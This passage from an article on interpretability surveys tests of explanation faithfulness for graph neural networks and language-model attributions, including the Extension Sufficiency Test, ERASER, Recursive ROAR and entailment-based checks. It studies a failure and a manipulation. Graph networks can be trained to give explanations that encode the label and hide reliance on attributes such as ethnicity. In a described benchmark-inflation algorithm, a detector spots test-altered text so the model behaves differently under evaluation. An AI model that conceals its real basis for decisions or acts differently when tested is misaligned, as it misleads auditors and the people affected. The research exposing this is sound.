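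The 2025 paper also proves that perfect faithfulness can be useless. Some networks are injective, meaning they give different outputs for any two different graphs. For such a network, changing anything outside an explanation changes the output at least slightly, so the only perfectly sufficient explanation is the complete input, which doesn't show the user which parts matter. In practice, a test therefore has to allow some change in the output, and the amount allowed affects which explanations pass.

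### Explanations that only encode the label

Self-explaining graph networks are meant to avoid these difficulties by building the explanation into the prediction. An extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subgraph still need not contain the evidence for the prediction.

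Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, labeled positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unrelated to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means positive and green means negative. The network's predictions are always correct, but each explanation is a single node that has nothing to do with the count.

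The extractor uses the explanation as a code to pass the answer to the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published types of self-explaining network can reach the best possible accuracy this way if every graph contains suitable nodes. Swapping the roles of green and violet would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the network predicts "negative" and names the green node. The usual tests give the following results:

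- Fid- keeps only the green node. There are now zero red and zero blue nodes, so blue has no majority, the extractor selects green again, and the prediction stays the same. The explanation looks sufficient.
- Robust Fid- removes random edges, but the label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. The prediction never changes, so the explanation looks sufficient here too.
- Fid+ removes the green node. The extractor can no longer send its code, and the classifier falls back to a probability of 0.5. The explanation looks necessary.

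The last result is misleading because the green node is necessary for the network to work, but only as a signal. The evidence is the majority of red nodes, which the explanation omits.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) to catch such cases. It keeps the explanation $R$ and tries many combinations of the remaining nodes and edges, looking for the largest change in the output:

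$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G}d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the complete network, including the extractor, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In the example, removing three red nodes leaves two red and three blue. The extractor switches to violet, the prediction changes to "positive", and the test rejects the explanation. Trying every combination would take too long, so the test samples them, using 50 per graph in the main experiments.

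### How many bad explanations the tests catch

To measure how often the tests catch such explanations, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to produce them on purpose. The training rewarded each network for correct predictions and its extractor for selecting prescribed, irrelevant nodes. These were the green and violet nodes in the coloured graphs (RBGV), background pixels in graphs of handwritten digits (MNISTsp), and punctuation in graphs of film-review sentences (SST2P). In most cases, accuracy fell only slightly, if at all. On MUTAG, one network's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 79.6 percent, while its explanations matched the prescribed ones with an F1 score of 95.0.

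The table gives the percentage of these explanations that each test rejected, as a range across three types of network. Higher is better. "Swap" is the test that replaces the surroundings of the explanation.

| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | Swap | Robust Fid- | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–3 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 99 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
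| SST2P | 8–51 | 9–44 | 7–14 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

On RBGV and SST2P, most of the bad explanations passed every test except EST, which missed about half of them. On MNISTsp and MUTAG, the swap test and robust Fid- caught most of the bad explanations. Existing tests can therefore be useful, but nobody can know in advance whether a new dataset will resemble MUTAG or RBGV. EST was the only test that did reasonably well on all four. A larger sample of altered graphs raised its rejection rate to about 65 percent, while the other tests levelled off at about 17 percent or didn't improve.

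A company could use such deliberate training to hide what its model relies on. A network could base its decisions on a protected attribute such as ethnicity while its explanations show only harmless ones. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to produce explanations that were close to the human-marked answers but left out attributes the networks relied on, so a convincing explanation doesn't rule out this kind of concealment.

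Similar explanations appeared without deliberate manipulation. A network called SMGNN, trained with its normal procedure, reached 98.9 percent accuracy on RBGV but often highlighted the green and violet nodes, and EST rejected 86.8 percent of its explanations. On the handwritten digits, it highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5 percent. However, Azzolin and colleagues had chosen settings that encourage short explanations, which makes a one-node code more likely. The failure is not inevitable, since the same network highlighted emotional words in film reviews and EST rejected only 4.3 percent of those explanations.

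One way to test an explanation is to run the network on it and check whether the network gives the same explanation again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, found that self-explaining networks often change their explanations when rerun this way, mainly by giving different scores to edges that the reference marks as unimportant. They reduce each edge's score in proportion to its change. With their adjustable penalty set to 1, an edge that scores 0.8 on the first run and 0.3 on the second ends up with $0.8\times(1-0.5)=0.4$. This helps remove unstable edges, but it wouldn't expose the green node as a coded explanation. When that node is the entire input, the extractor selects it again, so the explanation stays the same.

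EST may reject a faithful explanation because one of the altered graphs is unlike the training data and the network reacts to it unpredictably. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. That priority is sensible for an audit, but EST is less suitable for ranking explainers, since false rejections could change the order.

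EST also can't detect unnecessary parts of an explanation. If the explanation is the whole graph, EST has nothing left to remove and always passes it. This happened on the film reviews, where a network called GSAT returned entire sentences as explanations and EST rejected none of them. A low rejection rate is therefore informative only when reported with the size of the explanations.

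## Testing text explanations without known answers

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the text versions of the deletion and retention tests. Both depend on how much text the experimenter removes, so a single score has to combine several levels of removal.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in practice

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, rank the words by importance, remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn, and average the falls in the probability of the predicted label. If $E_k$ is the set of words removed at level $k$ and there are $K$ levels, the score is

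$$\mathrm{Comp}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[u(D)-u(D\setminus E_k)\big]$$

Level 0 is the intact text. For a 100-word review that a classifier labels positive, the results might look like this:

| Words removed | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fall | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

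The falls add up to 1.75, so comprehensiveness is 1.75/6, or about 0.29. For sufficiency, the experimenter keeps those words and removes the rest. If the probabilities are then 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.92, the average fall over the five levels is 0.13.

DeYoung and colleagues call these averages the "area over the perturbation curve", but the removal levels are unevenly spaced. Three of the five are at or below 10 percent, so the score favours methods that find a few decisive words. The area between the original probability and the curve, divided by the 50 percent range, would be 0.46 instead of 0.29. Scores from papers that use different levels are therefore not comparable.

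DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On FEVER, where a model judges factual claims against a source text, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME and 0.059 for gradients. Attention weights scored 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random rankings. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random rankings because lower sufficiency scores are better.

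### Grading a masking method by masking

LIME scores words by removing them, and the test also removes words, so LIME has an advantage over gradients and attention. The advantage is easiest to see when the test removes a single word. Leave-one-out picks the word whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can beat it if the test removes words the same way, even when the network is untrained.

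When a test removes more than one word, leave-one-out doesn't always score best, but a method that builds its scores by masking still has an advantage. For example, in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) score a token partly by how much masking it changes the model's output distribution. They test the scores with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which blank out tokens at random according to their scores and measure the change in the same distribution. HETA's other two components don't use masking, so the test isn't completely circular, but a good result partly confirms that one measure of masking's effect predicts another. Using different removal operations to build and test the explanation reduces this advantage.

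A model's developer can also exploit the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm designed to inflate ERASER's scores. It includes a detector for the kinds of altered text that the test uses, so the system can treat that text differently without changing its answers to ordinary text. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, the algorithm raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of random rankings from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2.

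### Retraining after each round of masking

ROAR, which retrains the model on masked text, can misjudge an explanation when the text repeats evidence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation names only "great", a model retrained without that word can learn to use "liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the explanation looks wrong even if the original model relied on "great".

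Their solution, Recursive ROAR, uses the same rounds of masking and rescoring that Madsen and colleagues later applied to models trained on masked text, but it retrains the model after every round. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, and the next round removes it. Written as a sum over evenly spaced levels, the score for the gap between random and targeted masking is

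$$\mathrm{RACU}=\frac{\sum_k (r_k-m_k)}{\sum_k (r_k-b)}$$

where $r_k$ is performance after random masking, $m_k$ is performance after masking the tokens ranked highest, and $b$ is performance with everything masked. For example, suppose random masking gives accuracies of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.70 at three levels, an explanation gives 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60, and a fully masked text gives 0.50. The score is then 0.38/0.88, or about 0.43. A score of 1 would mean that the first round of masking removed all the useful information.

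Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested three gradient methods on an LSTM and RoBERTa, and attention weights on the LSTM only, using eight datasets. No method was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a simple gradient and rarely justified the extra computation. On a set of medical records about diabetes, the simple gradient was judged faithful under Recursive ROAR but not under ordinary ROAR, which shows that redundancy can change whether a method is judged faithful.

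The study leaves out perturbation methods such as SHAP because the test needs explanations for the whole dataset at every level. It therefore doesn't show whether masking methods deserve their high scores in other evaluations.

### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh test an explanation by replacing the words it ranks as most important with natural text. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked passages with text that fits a given label. They first mask the top 10 percent of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the original model's second-choice label. If the original model's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10 percent, stopping at 50 percent. A better explanation should need fewer replacements to change the prediction.

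Edited texts were out of distribution for the instruction-following Gemma-2b much less often than texts with missing words. The rate was 1.3 to 2.6 percent with the two smaller editors and 6.4 to 10.9 percent with the largest, compared with at least 19.9 percent for any form of removal.

The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest editor, over 200 texts per dataset. Lower percentages are better, and failures count as 50%. AG-News contains news articles sorted into four topics.

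| Method | Film reviews: fine-tuned | Instruction-following | AG-News: fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out (zeroed token) | 35.5 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

On film reviews, gradients and leave-one-out beat random selection for both models. On AG-News, none of the four methods beat random selection for the instruction-following model. Integrated gradients was at a disadvantage in these tests because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it in only five steps, whereas Madsen, Meade and colleagues used 50.

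For the instruction-following model, different editors ranked the methods similarly, while other ways of replacing words gave inconsistent rankings. This is good evidence that the choice of editor matters less than the choice of removal operation. But the test measures where new words can change a prediction, and the original prediction didn't always depend on the words in those positions. In "I watched this wonderful film yesterday", an editor could replace "yesterday" with "unfortunately" and flip the label, even if "yesterday" had no effect on the original prediction. The editor may also exploit shortcuts in the model, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge.

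### Controlling how much text remains

Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the tests used for HETA, do not require a fixed number of words. They use each word's score as a probability. To test sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80 percent of random samples and gets a zero embedding in the rest. To test comprehensiveness, the same word keeps its embedding in only 20 percent of samples.

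*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that the soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests favour methods with high average scores, because these methods keep more text in the sufficiency test and remove more in the comprehensiveness test. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS (sufficiency score, higher is better) of 0.132, while the gradient method DeepLIFT kept 20 words and scored 0.087.

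Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the scores average a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. For $\pi=0.4$, setting $\alpha=0.5$ turns the first method's scores into 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, while the second method requires an $\alpha$ of about 3.5. Both then keep 1.6 words on average, and each method still ranks the words in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve.

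With this correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency on film reviews for both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. It averaged 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. But the Llama average depends heavily on one of the five datasets, BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. (Scores can exceed 1 because the test divides by the effect of blanking out the whole text.) Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM has a lower average on Llama than raw attention, DeepLIFT and Value Zeroing.

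Huang and Chan also report that the attribution methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They don't know whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, a good area score doesn't mean the five highest-ranked words are the right ones. The correction controls the amount of text but still uses zero embeddings, which can be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

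### Testing explanations of generated sentences

A chatbot can express the same fact in many ways, so a test on generated text should check whether the fact survives. Rezaee and colleagues let the model write a new response from the altered prompt. They then use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to check whether the new response still implies the original sentence. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be this score. They compute

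$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathcal{F}(\text{only the selected sentences})-\mathcal{F}(\text{all the others})$$

They call the two terms sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their comprehensiveness measures what remains after removal, so a lower value is better, whereas in ERASER a higher value is better.

On biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts, the proposed explainer, ESCI, had a gap of 0.108. The gap was 0.131 for a version of LIME that uses only the generated text, 0.060 for a simple search for matching strings, and −0.244 for random selection.

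The random baseline's low score partly reflects how few sentences it selects. A random half of the prompt has an expected gap of 0, because the selected and unselected halves are interchangeable. A smaller random selection has a negative expected gap, because keeping only a few sentences preserves less than removing a few. The baseline is deliberately sparse, so beating it doesn't show that an explainer picks better sentences than a random selection as large as its own.

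The ranking also depends on how one measures survival. When Rezaee and colleagues replaced entailment with the probability of the original sentence, string matching rose to 0.725, while LIME scored 0.421 and ESCI 0.124. They prefer entailment because probabilities favour methods that build their scores from the same probabilities. But string matching doesn't use them, so its high score more likely comes from finding facts that the model copied almost word for word.

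Their entailment score ignores the "neutral" verdict, so it can be high even when a fact is missing. Suppose a new biography doesn't mention the person's birthplace, and the entailment model gives raw scores of −2 for "implied", −3 for "contradicted" and 4 for "neutral". The entailment score for the birthplace is then 0.73. Including "neutral" would bring it below 0.01.

### Why masking scores can't rank models

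Researchers also use masking scores to compare models, assuming that a model with higher scores is more interpretable. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) shows why this doesn't work. For BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks, the researchers ranked the words in each text with integrated gradients, then replaced them one at a time with the unknown-word token until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words replaced, and a text whose label never changes counts as fully replaced.

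| | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1: RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity: BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity: RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed: BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Label never changed: RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

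In detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, the two models are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. The difference comes from the texts whose labels never changed. For the other texts, the figures imply that BERT changed its label after an average of about 67 percent of the words were removed, and RoBERTa after only 16 percent. The fidelity ranking therefore depends on how the score counts texts whose labels never change. These averages don't show that RoBERTa is more interpretable, because they cover different texts for each model.

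About 91 percent of the comments in the validation set are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so the correct label usually stays the same. If the tested comments had a similar mix, BERT must have mislabelled many harmless comments as toxic once they contained enough unknown-word tokens, and these errors would explain its higher fidelity.

Crothers and colleagues also found that masking moved the models' internal representations away from those of ordinary texts. In the film reviews, which averaged about 12 tokens, replacing two important words moved a review's representation far outside the usual range. A few replacements had less effect on longer texts, but changing their labels usually took many more. The representations of Wikipedia comments moved less in RoBERTa than in BERT, which may explain why RoBERTa's labels were more stable.

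Masking important words can also resemble an adversarial attack, a small edit that changes a model's prediction but not the correct label. In one example, a BERT classifier labelled an article about a Venezuelan recall vote "World News". An attack changed "vote" to "election", and the label became "Business News". Replacing "vote" with the unknown-word token had the same effect. The article is still about Venezuelan politics, so a robust classifier should keep its original label, but doing so would lower the fidelity score.

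An earlier study suggested that training on adversarial examples raises faithfulness scores. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 such models and found no consistent pattern. RoBERTa's fidelity on unaltered Civil Comments rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack used in training. Its fidelity on film reviews stayed close to the original 45.5, ranging from 42.0 to 49.2.

They propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking" and using it to compare explanations of the same model, but not across models. They also recommend considering whether removing words should change the correct label, and whether it is desirable for a model to depend on a few words. The study used only one attribution method, integrated gradients, so some of the differences could arise because that method works better on one model than the other. That would be another reason not to treat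 fidelity as a property of the model.

### When the model already knows the answer

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a large language model may answer from memory, in which case a deletion test shows no effect however good the explanation is. This limits the results of Rezaee and colleagues, whose entailment score was still 0.512 after they removed the sentences ESCI had selected. They attribute the limited fall to the model's ability to write plausible text from memory.

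If the answer doesn't change when the text is removed, that is still evidence against an explanation in which the text was necessary. For example, if a model gives 1997 as the Cassini probe's launch year both with and without the source passage, the passage wasn't necessary for that answer.

But the model may still have used the passage, because its memory can substitute for the passage, just as one of the two identical toxic groups can for the other. Changing the year in the passage to 1994 tests this. If the model then answers 1994, it uses the passage when it is there. If it still answers 1997, it is probably relying on memory. An explanation that highlights the passage can therefore fail a deletion test and still describe how the model behaves when the passage is present.

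The objection about refusals is harder to answer. When damaged text makes a model refuse, the probability of the original answer drops sharply, so the test counts the removed words as important evidence. The refusal shows that the alteration affected the model, but not that the removed words supported the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may also respond to patterns in rewritten text, for example by favoring text it generated itself, so using an editor doesn't fully solve the problem.

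These objections limit what a single result can show, but some perturbation tests are still useful. If removing the highlighted words changes the answer far more often than removing other words does, and refusals don't explain the difference, the explanation has identified text that affects the model's answer.

### A procedure for testing text explanations

The following procedure addresses most of these problems for a single model:

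1. **Run the model without the context.** Keep the question and remove all the text that the explanation covers. If the answer stays the same, report the example separately, because a deletion test can't show much there. Changing a fact in the text can show whether the model reads it.
2. **Compare with random selections of the same length.** If an explanation removes three sentences with 60 tokens in total, remove three random sentences with about 60 tokens. Use at least ten random selections per text, and subtract their average effect from the effect of the explanation.
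3. **Use two removal operations.** Choose at least one that the explainer did not use to build its scores. For a chatbot, these could be deleting sentences and replacing them with neutral text of similar length. If the explanation beats the random selections under only one operation, restrict the conclusion to that operation.
4. **Count refusals separately.** Suppose removing the explanation changes 60 answers out of 100, including 25 refusals, and random removal changes 30, including 20 refusals. The explanation then causes 35 changes to a different answer, against 10 for random removal. If nearly all the extra changes were refusals, the result would say little about the evidence for the answer.
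5. **Report an interval over examples.** Calculate the difference from the random baseline for each text, then the average and its uncertainty. With 200 texts, an average advantage of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.10. With 50 texts, it would run from about −0.02 to 0.14, so the advantage could be due to chance.

If the model's answers vary between runs, evaluators should repeat each condition several times and average the results for each text before calculating the interval. Treating ten runs on one text as ten separate examples would make the interval too narrow.
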